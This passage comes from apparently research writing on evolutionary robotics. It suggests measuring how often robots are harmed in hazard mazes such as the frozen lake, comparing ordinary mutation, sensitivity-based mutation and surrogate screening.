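Lehman recommends adding hazards such as deep holes to the maze tasks that evolutionary researchers already use, so that they can compare methods by how often the robot is harmed. The frozen lake already has holes, so experimenters could start a genetic algorithm there from a few safe controllers, with no filter, and count the falls under ordinary mutation, sensitivity-based mutation and surrogate screening.
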